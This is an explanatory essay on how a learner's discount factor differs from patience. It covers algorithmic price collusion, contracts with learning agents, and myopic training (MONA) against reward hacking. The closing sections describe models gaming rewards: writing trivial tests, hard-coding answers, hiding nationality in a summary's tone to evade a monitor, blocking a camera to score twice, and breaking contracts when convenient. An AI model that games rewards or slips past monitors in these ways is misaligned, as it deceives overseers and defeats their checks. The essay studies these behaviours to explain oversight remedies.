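Calvano and colleagues believe that old experience fades quickly when γ is low, so the seller's estimates depend heavily on the rival's last few random prices while the rival is still experimenting. This would make it harder to learn which price is best. One could test this explanation by reducing α together with γ, so that the weight of the newest reward stays at 0.0075. At γ = 0.35, α would have to be about 0.012.

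γ also affects the starting estimates, which equal a seller's average profit against a random rival divided by 1−γ. At 0.95 they are 20 times one period's profit, and at 0.35 about 1.5 times. At the other extreme, the profit gain also declines when γ gets very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work poorly.

In cartel theory, the discount factor is a preference and has none of these side effects. A manager with a lower δ gives less weight to next year's profit, but the model doesn't imply that she forgets last year's profit faster.

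### Genuine and spurious collusion

Sellers can also end up charging high prices without any threat of punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated the market from the cartel example, with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. Its sellers had a γ of 0 and no memory of past prices, so they could neither punish a price cut nor give weight to future punishment. Across 100 runs, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06, although the highest competitive equilibrium price was 2.13.

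These sellers always chose the price with the highest estimate and updated only that estimate. All the estimates started between 10 and 20, although no price could earn more than 8. Any price a seller tried therefore earned less than estimated, and its estimate fell until another price had a higher one. The sellers kept switching prices in this way until both happened to charge the same price and each earned more from it than its estimate for any other price. After that, both sellers kept charging that price.

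In one run, the sellers settled at a price of 8.89, where each earned 3.45. A seller that charged one step less would have earned almost 6.8. But the estimated value of that lower price had fallen earlier, when the rival was charging that price or less, and nothing in the procedure would correct the estimate.

In another version, each seller worked out what each of the 100 prices would have earned against the rival's latest price and updated every estimate. Prices then reached 2.13 within about 105 periods. When sellers updated only one estimate, adding more sellers also reduced the share of runs that ended above the competitive price, from 71.5% with three sellers to 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten.

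Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, a seller keeps its price high because its rival would punish a cut, whereas in spurious collusion a cut would be profitable but the seller has failed to learn this. They attributed the results of Asker and colleagues to the high starting estimates, which make the sellers try each price in turn instead of exploring at random.

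To test this, they ran 1,000 simulations of each method in a similar market with 15 prices. With random exploration and neutral starting estimates, sellers without memory ended up charging prices within one step of the lowest price above cost. Sellers with a one-period memory also competed when γ was low. Their prices rose with γ, until the sellers earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts. With high starting estimates, prices were high even without memory or with γ close to 0, and the sellers didn't punish cuts.

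The strongest evidence for treating γ as patience comes from its effect on prices. When the pricing algorithms explore well and have a record of past price cuts, changing γ affects prices much as changing two firms' patience would in theory. Without that record, the high prices disappear.

Asker and colleagues are less optimistic about random exploration, because adding it to their sellers reduced prices only to a limited extent. But these sellers still had high starting estimates, and they explored for only twice as long as the original ones had taken to settle. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues tried mixtures of the two methods and found that prices moved closer to cost as random exploration became more important. So the results are compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about how much exploration a real seller would be willing to do, since each experiment means charging a price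 that currently looks worse than the best one.

Asker and colleagues also studied sellers with a positive γ. Prices were above the competitive level even when the sellers updated every estimate, though lower than when they updated one estimate at a time. The researchers compared sellers with and without memory and concluded that a significant part of the increase had nothing to do with punishment. A positive γ can therefore raise prices partly through threats and partly for other reasons.

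### High prices from slow or incomplete learning

A high γ can also delay the return to competition. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) study sellers that have no memory but never stop experimenting. They prove that, as experiments become rare, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run. Their simulations eventually reached that outcome too, but at high discount factors the time this took grew faster than exponentially.

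A high γ contributes to the delay because a seller that experiments with a bad price can end up with an estimate for it that is nearly as high as the estimate for the best price. In Q-learning, the seller moves its estimate for the price it just tried towards a target, here its latest profit plus γ times its best current estimate. Suppose the best price earns 1 per period, so that its estimate settles at 1/(1−γ), and another price earns nothing. At γ = 0.95, the best price has an estimate of 20, and trying the other price moves that price's estimate towards 19. At γ = 0.35, the two figures are 1.54 and 0.54.

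These inflated estimates interrupt the price war that would otherwise lead to competitive prices. The sellers undercut each other until their low prices earn too little to support the estimates, and then both return to higher prices. Each round reduces the estimates, but further experiments raise them again.

Xu and Zhao approximate the process as a random walk towards the competitive outcome, in which steps back are usually more likely than steps forward. If a step back had probability 0.6 and a step forward 0.4, each extra step of distance would multiply the expected time by roughly 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A higher γ increases the distance and makes forward steps less likely, so the expected time is multiplied more times and by a larger factor. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from experimenting with unprofitable prices, the process reached the competitive outcome in a manageable time.

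A simulation that stops too early could therefore show memoryless sellers charging more at a high γ than at a low one. This would look like an effect of patience, even though sellers that can't remember a price cut can't punish it. That possibility weakens any argument for genuine collusion that relies only on prices rising with γ. Stopping too early probably doesn't explain the main result of the 2020 study, where sellers without memory ended close to the competitive price.

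Sellers with memory can also settle on a high price because they never learned the alternative. Chica and colleagues consider sellers that experiment until a deadline and afterwards always choose the price with the highest estimate. They prove that the sellers will charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline:

1. In the states that matter for later play, the high price has the highest estimate.
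2. When both sellers have just charged the high price, no other price has an estimate above $\pi_C/(1-\gamma)$, the value of charging the high price forever.

Both conditions concern the sellers' estimates, so they can hold even when undercutting would be profitable. Chica and colleagues also prove that sellers can reach these conditions by chance when every estimate starts at 0. If both sellers happen to draw the high price in every period before the deadline, their estimates for that price rise while their estimates for lower prices stay at 0. The sellers never try undercutting, so they don't learn that it would be profitable.

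γ affects this process too. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a profit of 1 per period, 100 updates bring the estimate for the repeated price to about 1 at γ = 0 and to 10.6 at γ = 0.95. The sellers' exploration rule favours prices with higher estimates, so a higher γ makes them more likely to go on repeating the same price.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of this lock-in. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound can't exceed 1 in 50,625, though the true probability may be much higher because the bound counts only one path to it. The same argument applies to any price that earns both sellers a profit, including a competitive one. Chica and colleagues classify this kind of lock-in as spurious collusion.

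The sellers in the 2020 study had many more chances to learn about undercutting. In the experiment that varied γ, they tried each price in each state about 20 times through random exploration alone. At a γ of 0.95, their final policies earned on average only 0.2% less than the best possible response to the rival, and about half of the sessions ended in an exact equilibrium for the prices the sellers actually charged. Together with the punishments, these results make genuine collusion the best explanation of those high prices. In training, the sellers had repeatedly faced a trade-off between a gain now and a loss later, which is the situation in which a policy is most likely to inherit its training discount.

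### What a regulator could get wrong

Suppose a competition authority obtains a firm's pricing code and finds a γ of 0.95. If the program changes prices every hour, treating γ as a measure of the firm's patience would imply that the firm values a dollar of profit tomorrow at only 29 cents today. A firm with an annual δ of 0.9 has an hourly δ of about 0.99999. Such a firm is patient enough to sustain almost any cartel, whatever value of γ its engineers choose.

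The authority might also make the mistake of clearing a firm because its program has a γ of 0, on the grounds that a short-sighted seller can't be part of a cartel. In the study by Asker and colleagues, the sellers had a γ of 0 and their customers paid about four times the competitive price. A high γ is weak evidence of collusion, because the outcome also depends on memory, exploration and starting estimates.

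A cap on γ could be a useful remedy in some markets. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, a cap of 0.35 would have removed most of the profit gain. It would change what the programs learn without changing how patient their owners are. The cap would do little about high prices caused by high starting estimates. It would also have no effect on a policy that a firm had already trained and frozen, and a developer could get around it by including predicted future profits in the reward.

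Improving how the program learns may be a better way to address spurious collusion. Asker and colleagues had their sellers use the fact that customers buy less at higher prices to correct the estimates for prices they hadn't charged. This reduced prices far more than random experiments did. It might not be enough against genuine collusion, since even sellers that updated every estimate charged more than the competitive price when γ was positive.

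An authority that reads γ as patience could also expect a seller to behave the same way against any rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners and turned off exploration, the average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, although γ hadn't changed. As the sellers continued to learn, most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. The high prices depended on what each pair had learned together, so an authority would need to test each program against the rivals it competes with.

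Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the algorithms and run them in a simulation of the market, forcing one program to cut its price to see whether the others punish it. Chica and colleagues warn that a test for punishment can miss sellers that have never learned to undercut. Authorities should therefore also calculate whether the cut raised the program's profit. If it raised profit and no rival responded, the high price probably results from a failure of learning. If rivals responded and the cut lowered profit, the high price is probably collusive, even though the programs never communicated. US law generally allows such pricing because the firms made no agreement.

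Market data alone rarely show whether algorithms keep prices high through the threat of retaliation or because they haven't learned that lower prices would be more profitable. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins up to 38% higher after stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. The researchers couldn't observe what the algorithms had learned, so either explanation could account for the increase.

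## Contracts with agents that learn from past pay

The deferred bonuses and relational contracts described earlier rely on the agent considering future pay. An agent may instead repeat whatever has paid best so far. A principal can't predict such an agent's response from the contract's terms alone, because the response also depends on what she paid before.

### Regret and mean-based learning

Computer scientists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the single best action throughout. If a learner earns 180 over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed action would have earned 200, its regret is 20. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round approaches 0.

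Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they favour the action with the highest total payoff so far. An action's total includes what it would have earned in rounds when the learner chose something else. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) define a learner as mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most ε whenever that action's total trails another's by more than εT, where T is the number of rounds and ε shrinks towards 0 as T grows. With 10,000 rounds and an ε of 0.01, an action that trails by more than 100 is chosen with probability at most 1%.

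This definition has no discount factor. The learner gives the first and latest rounds equal weight and future rounds none.

### A hundred unpaid rounds

Suppose effort costs an agent 0.2 per round and always succeeds, while idling costs nothing and always fails. The principal pays 0.4 per success for 100 rounds, then nothing.

In the paid rounds, effort earns the agent 0.2 per round after its cost, so the total for effort reaches 20 while the total for idling stays at 0. Once the pay stops, each round of effort reduces its total by 0.2. A mean-based learner keeps working until the total for effort falls back to 0, which takes about 100 unpaid rounds.

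A forward-looking agent who knows the terms stops working as soon as the pay stops. After that, effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 and brings no immediate or later benefit, so it isn't worthwhile at any δ. No discount factor can therefore explain the learner's unpaid work.

The principal gains nothing from this persistence. She pays 40 in total for 200 rounds of effort, or 0.2 per round, and she could have bought the same effort at that price with a fixed contract.

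A learner that gives more weight to recent rounds stops working without pay sooner. Consider a Q-learning agent that has a learning rate of 0.15, starts with estimates of 0, and never tries idling. It works for five unpaid rounds with γ = 0 and 57 with γ = 0.95, because old estimates fade more slowly when γ is high, as they did for the pricing programs. It would switch sooner if it sometimes tried idling. A planner would not work even one unpaid round, however patient it was.

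### When paying first and then stopping is profitable

The principal can profit from a learner's persistence if the learner has a third option. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a success is worth 1 to the principal.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
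| High effort | 1/2 | 1 |

If the principal pays 1/3 for each success, moderate effort becomes just worthwhile for the agent. If she pays 2/3, high effort becomes as good for the agent as moderate effort. Either contract earns her an average of 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds, and no fixed contract earns her more.

Now suppose she pays slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table ignores the small extra payment.

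| | Rounds 1–600 | Rounds 601–1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's choice | High effort | Moderate effort |
| Principal's earnings | 200 | 300 |
| Learner's earnings | 100 | −100 |
| Total for high effort at the end | 100 | −200 |
| Total for moderate effort at the end | 100 | 0 |

The principal earns 500, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract. The learner credits moderate effort with what it would have earned, so moderate effort has a total of 100 when the pay stops, even though the learner hasn't yet chosen it. That credit lasts for 600 unpaid rounds.

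In the two-action example, the principal had to overpay for effort to build up its credit, and the agent's unpaid work only made up for the overpayment. Here she earns as much in the paid rounds as she would under the best fixed contract, so building up credit for moderate effort costs her nothing extra.

The learner's regret is still zero. It earned nothing overall, but always idling or always making moderate effort would also have earned nothing, and always making high effort would have lost 200. An agent with a no-regret guarantee can therefore still work half the time for no net gain.

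Swap regret is a stricter standard. It measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. Replacing moderate effort with idling would have saved the learner 100 here. Guruganesh and colleagues note that against an agent with no swap regret, the principal can't do better than the best fixed contract. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) proves a similar limit for a broader class of problems, even when the principal knows the agent's algorithm.

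Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, the best plan against a mean-based learner is always to offer one contract for a time and then pay nothing. They call this a free-fall contract because the learner falls through successively less costly actions once the pay stops. The best plan starts at a payment level that leaves the agent indifferent between two actions, and ends when the average payment offered so far has fallen to a level that also does this. If the best starting and ending levels are the same, the best plan is a fixed contract. With two actions, effort becomes worthwhile at only one payment level, so the principal can't do better than a fixed contract. With more than two possible outcomes, other plans can do slightly better than free-fall contracts. In one example with four actions, the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round,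 while another plan earns at least 0.764.

Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases in which the learner and the principal both earn far more than under the best fixed contract, because the early payments buy much more productive effort. In those cases, a learner that switched to a no-swap-regret algorithm would protect itself from exploitation but earn less.

The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. In the example above, if it ends after 600 rounds, she has earned only what a fixed contract would have paid her. If it continues past round 1,200, the learner starts idling, and by round 1,500 the principal's average is back to 1/3. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage she can guarantee shrinks towards zero as her uncertainty about the end date grows. Her profit therefore depends on how well she knows the end date, and the agent's δ does not affect it.

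Outside this simple setting, a good plan can be hard to find even with a known end date. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) showed that in some games, a player can earn more against a mean-based learner than by committing to any one strategy against an opponent who responds optimally. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result applies to a wide class of mean-based learners, even when the planner knows the learner's exact update rule.

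### When the principal learns and the agent plans ahead

In other research, the principal learns and δ remains a trait of the agent. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a seller of online advertising space who repeatedly offers a price to the same buyer without knowing what the space is worth to her. The buyer knows how the seller sets prices, so she may reject a price below what the space is worth to her to get the seller to lower the next one.

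In one of their algorithms, the price starts at 1 and falls by a fixed percentage after each rejection. Suppose the space is worth 0.5 to the buyer, each rejection lowers the price by 1%, and many rounds remain. Accepting a price p from now on is worth (0.5 − p)/(1−δ) to her. Rejecting it once and then accepting the lower price is worth δ(0.5 − 0.99p)/(1−δ). She therefore rejects any price above

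$$\frac{0.5\,(1-\delta)}{1-0.99\,\delta}.$$

| Buyer's δ | Highest price she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 |

Patience made relational contracts easier to sustain, but here it makes the buyer better at misleading the seller.

Amin and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with an ideal, which is what he would earn if he knew the buyer's value and she accepted every price up to it. With price cuts of a suitable size, his shortfall over T rounds is at most proportional to √T/(1−δ). Over a million rounds with a value of 0.5, their bound on the shortfall is about 4% of the ideal revenue if δ is 0.9 and about 40% if δ is 0.99. At 0.999, the bound exceeds the ideal revenue, so it guarantees him no revenue. They prove that if the buyer doesn't discount at all, every pricing algorithm can lose a fixed share of the ideal revenue, however long the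 relationship lasts.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the principal should react slowly. If she waits D rounds before using what the agent did, the agent's choice today can't affect her behaviour until then. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything from that point on is worth at most

$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}$$

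to the agent, so it won't give up more than that today to mislead her. To keep this amount below 0.01, she has to wait 66 rounds if δ is 0.9 and 917 rounds if δ is 0.99. For some settings, Haghtalab and colleagues also give a method for a principal who doesn't know δ, which runs several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays.

Both papers write the agent's discount factor as γ, although it is a preference discount, δ, in the sense used here. A seller who faces an automated bidder might therefore mistake the γ in the bidder's training code for this discount and use it to choose the delay. If that γ is 0.99, he would wait 917 rounds. But if the bidder learned from separate auctions in which its bids had no effect on later prices, it never had a reason to hold out, and the delay would only slow the seller's learning.

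By contrast, a seller can extract the full value of the goods from a mean-based buyer, which is more than he could get from a strategic one, according to an earlier result cited in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025). The patient planner in the table pays as little as a tenth of what the space is worth to her, while the learner can end up paying its full value.

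### Contracts between reinforcement learners

The difference between learners and planners matters most when the terms change. When the terms stay the same for long enough, the two may end up making the same choices. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much effort, such as tokens, to spend. The principal and the agent learned by trial and error, with payoffs calibrated on two standard sets of test questions. Both converged to choices close to those that theory predicts for rational parties.

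A learner can also respond to a change in pay at once if it uses the offer to determine its pay. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) includes an agent that adds the payment offered for each action to that action's average past reward, then picks the action with the highest sum. In the two-action example, this agent learns from experience that effort costs 0.2. When the offer falls from 0.4 to 0, the sum for effort falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and the agent stops working. The hundred unpaid rounds therefore result from learning about pay through experience, which this agent does not do.

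Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the offer into the agent's policy. In each state, the principal offers a contract, and the policy takes both the state and the contract as inputs. The agent values an action at

$$\text{expected payment now}+\bar Q(s,a),$$

where the second term is a learned estimate of everything else, including the cost of the action and discounted later rewards. One γ, defined as part of the task, applies to both the principal and the agent.

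Such an agent responds immediately to a change in today's payment, but its estimates of later payments still reflect the principal's old policy. Suppose that in training, effort cost the agent 0.2 and also led to a payment of 0.3 in the next round. With γ = 0.9, the learned term for effort is −0.2 + 0.27 = 0.07. If the principal cancels all payments and the agent no longer updates, it will keep working for a later payment that will not come. With γ = 0.5, the term is −0.05 and the agent stops. So γ can affect how a trained agent responds to new contract terms if its policy stores values that depend on γ.

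Ivanov and colleagues tested their method on the Coin Game, in which two players move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other player's colour. The two earn most together if each leaves the other's coins alone, but self-interested players tend to take them. The principal learned payments that led the players to earn as much together as fully cooperative players would. These payments totalled just over 30% of the players' combined reward. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which gave the players a constant share of the combined reward, worked much less well.

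To check the contracts, Ivanov and colleagues trained new players from scratch under the principal's learned policy. The new players followed its recommendations in about 80–90% of states, and their combined reward was close to the level reached in training. This is good evidence that the contracts work on agents that can learn under them, but it doesn't show how players trained under other terms would respond if their policies could no longer change.

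*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also trains a principal and several agents together, using policy gradients and contracts that pay each agent a share of its measured reward. The agents again keep adjusting as the terms change, unlike many deployed programs.

### Planner, learner and trained policy

A principal must therefore distinguish three kinds of agent. A planner works out the consequences of the contract's terms before it acts. A learner still updates its estimates or its policy in response to its pay. A trained policy's weights no longer change, so new terms affect it only if they appear in its input and it has learned to respond to such terms.

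| | Planner | Learner still updating | Trained policy with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response when pay for effort falls from 0.4 to 0 | Stops at once | Works about 100 more rounds if it is mean-based | May stop at once or never stop |
| What the response depends on | The terms, and δ if payoffs come at different dates | Past pay and the update rule, which may include γ | What it observes and what it learned in training |

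If a brand's marketing agent has fixed weights and never sees its pay, doubling or abolishing its commission does not change how it advertises. The agent's owner may care about the commission, however, and respond by retraining or replacing the agent. The contract then affects the advertising through the owner, so the relevant discount factor is the owner's δ.

A trained language model may still behave like a learner if it can read a record of past pay. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) distinguishes continual learning, which changes a model's weights, from in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information in its input without changing them. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models often behaved as no-regret learners in repeated games and other standard tests, where they saw how every option had performed.

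But this ability varies widely between models. *S1CogBench* (2026) tested several on a task in which the better of two options changed from time to time. One model, Intern, chose the new best option 42% of the time in the first five trials after a change, and 91% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Another, Minitaur, chose the same option in all 800 trials, although the probability it reported for that option ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. A principal who cut Minitaur's pay for that option might see no change in its choices.

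A model may also not respond to the terms of its pay, even when the prompt states them. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that something counts as an incentive only if the agent's policy takes it into account. In an experiment with 240 runs, two models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects of the wording. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but that may be only because a model with more computation solves more problems. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies in which models did respond to pay, with behaviour that changed with the contract and with what the other party could observe.

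Su also proposes treating an agent's discount factor as a design choice for developers, who could, for instance, give the agent a lasting identity and memory. In Su's model, a longer-lasting identity makes the agent value future rewards more, so it will work hard for a smaller bonus. This follows if the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but a language model may not. Memory might instead give the language model a longer record of past pay to learn from, which would make it a better learner but not more patient.

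*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate and carry out contracts that extended over time, and found that they violated the terms when it was convenient. An economist might attribute this to a low δ, but a model that had never learned to connect a violation with its later consequences would behave the same way. A larger future reward would do little to make such a model comply.

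The brand can learn which kind of agent it has by changing the announcement and the payments separately. It could first announce a lower commission but keep paying the old one. An agent that plans, or a trained policy that has learned to read contracts, should respond if it believes the announcement. A learner that relies on past pay won't respond until the payments fall. A trained policy that sees neither the terms nor its pay won't respond to either change.

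## Long contracts and short training horizons as remedies for gaming

Suppose a brand discovers that its marketing agent is gaming the sales figures by pushing goods on customers who will return them next month. An economist would probably suggest holding back part of the commission until the returns are in. Some AI safety researchers would suggest myopic training, which means retraining the agent so that only an action's immediate reward reinforces it. The two remedies look like opposite settings of the same parameter, because deferred pay depends on later results and myopic training ignores them.

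Deferred pay moves a payoff to a date when the principal knows more, without changing the agent's δ. Myopic training changes which consequences of an action can reinforce that action while the program learns. It doesn't move any payoffs.

The two remedies also suit different kinds of gaming. Long contracts help when a manager moves shipments from one year to another, as the Heinz managers did, because the next year's accounts are likely to show the effect. They help much less if the agent can tamper with the evidence in the meantime. A manager who keeps the books for the next five years can falsify them to protect her bonus, and a larger bonus gives her more reason to do it. Myopic training is meant for programs that can similarly use an early action to corrupt a later measurement.

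### The MONA objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who is rating its answers. In multi-step reward hacking, the undesired strategy takes several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high return but insufficient alone. The paper's method addresses only multi-step hacking.

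MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state s, training looks for the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another program. No later reward enters the formula, so the training discount is in effect 0, and all the foresight has to come from the overseer.

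Before approving an action, the overseer may ask the agent to explain its plan, may consult a language model, or may spend months on research. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

The overseer doesn't need to know the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future value that an expert would obtain, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert in the bus-engine problem never replaces an engine. With a discount factor of 0.9, a low-mileage engine is worth 3.45 to her and a high-mileage one is worth 2. If the overseer bases approval on these values, replacing a high-mileage engine scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45 = 2.61 and keeping it scores 2, so the program learns to replace the engine, which the expert never does.

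The drawback of MONA is that the program won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see their merits. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

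A developer can make training myopic without changing γ. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step pieces before the update, so there are no later rewards to discount. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, uses the same approach with γ set to 1.0, so someone who read only that setting would wrongly conclude that the training was as far-sighted as possible.

The pieces can also be longer than one step. Rewards within a piece then count fully or almost fully, and rewards after it don't count at all. A discount instead reduces the weight of later rewards gradually.

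### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues make the effect on incentives precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the objective. In ordinary training, such a chain exists for every later step j:

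$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j .$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. With MONA, the agent optimizes only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step. Neither depends on later states, so the agent has control incentives only over these two rewards and the state its action directly affects.

The proof relies almost entirely on the diagram, so the theorem applies to the training only as far as the diagram describes it accurately. If the overseer waits to see an action's results before approving it, arrows run from later states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states. The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad plan sound convincing.

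### A program that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a penalty for length, and it had ten times the weight of the score for the tests.

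Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1, and the code passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total is 1.1 with trivial tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so ordinary training reinforces trivial tests. One-step training counts only the 0.1 that both kinds earn, so neither has an advantage.

Lowering γ would be a weaker remedy here. The advantage of trivial tests is 0.4γ, which is still positive at γ = 0.1. A discount can stop this hack only if trivial tests also reduce the program's immediate reward.

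After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its test was a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it usually returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate tests that neither model had written. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and confirmed that both models had tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't due to a failure to discover it.

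However, the approval did not reward coverage. MONA removed the pressure to write trivial tests but added none to write thorough ones, so the variety in its tests probably came from the model's earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues had also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

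The model could still hack within a single step. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty made this a poor strategy, but MONA training did not discourage it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on later results. The same language model summarised a loan application and then used its own summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The data were built so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

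The model given ordinary training scored above that limit without alerting the monitor. It described applicants of one nationality more favourably than otherwise identical applicants of the other, and its decisions followed the tone of the descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

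Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on a trial run instead. A separate model with fixed weights read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the hack came back. The summariser learned to convey nationality through tone, because a favourable tone led the fixed model to grant the loan.

This is strong evidence that a short horizon isn't enough to prevent gaming. The update covered a single step in both versions, which differed only in whether the approval came from a judgement of the summary or from the summary's effects.

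The evidence that the model learned to evade the monitor is weaker. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, so the monitor may have contributed little to this behavior.

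Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack. In an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, they expected two bidding agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents found ways to share their price limits, including codes hidden in their opening bids, but eventually went back to competing. Agents trained with MONA also ended up competing, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from MONA.

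### Blocking the camera

The longest tasks were in a simulated grid of 16 squares, where an agent had up to 50 steps to push boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted it to deliver only one box, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If delivering one box takes 10 steps and delivering both this way takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 for one box and 1.75 for both.

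Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for different optimisation horizons. They based the approval on the value of a policy that delivered one box, so the overseer was perfect by construction. With a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which it blocked the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though some horizons were still long enough for the task but too short for the hack. With no approval, the one-step agent couldn't complete the task reliably, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. In practice a developer rarely knows how many steps a hack would take.

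Heath gives the final figures from a version that trained neural networks, using data that the original team released.

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the data contain, but they aren't an independent replication because Heath didn't retrain those programs. The last row comes from new experiments in which one classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. That program trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It seldom completed the task, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also attributes the result to too little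 training.

### The dispute over myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues explain their theorem by writing that an agent won't choose a hack it knows how to carry out, because it does not "care" about the returns from a future action. They also warn that MONA doesn't guarantee a policy free of multi-step hacks. These statements are consistent if "care" describes only the training objective, which gives no credit for later returns. The finished policy may still pursue those returns for other reasons.

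Those reasons could come from earlier training, if developers have given a language model a character with goals of its own, or from the model's reasoning while it works. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that thinks about its goals and picks a single action that commits its future self to those goals. They credit this concern largely to discussions such as those of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020.

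A hack can also arise by luck. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. This happens if, for example, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent could similarly stumble into a long hack if each step towards it happened to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

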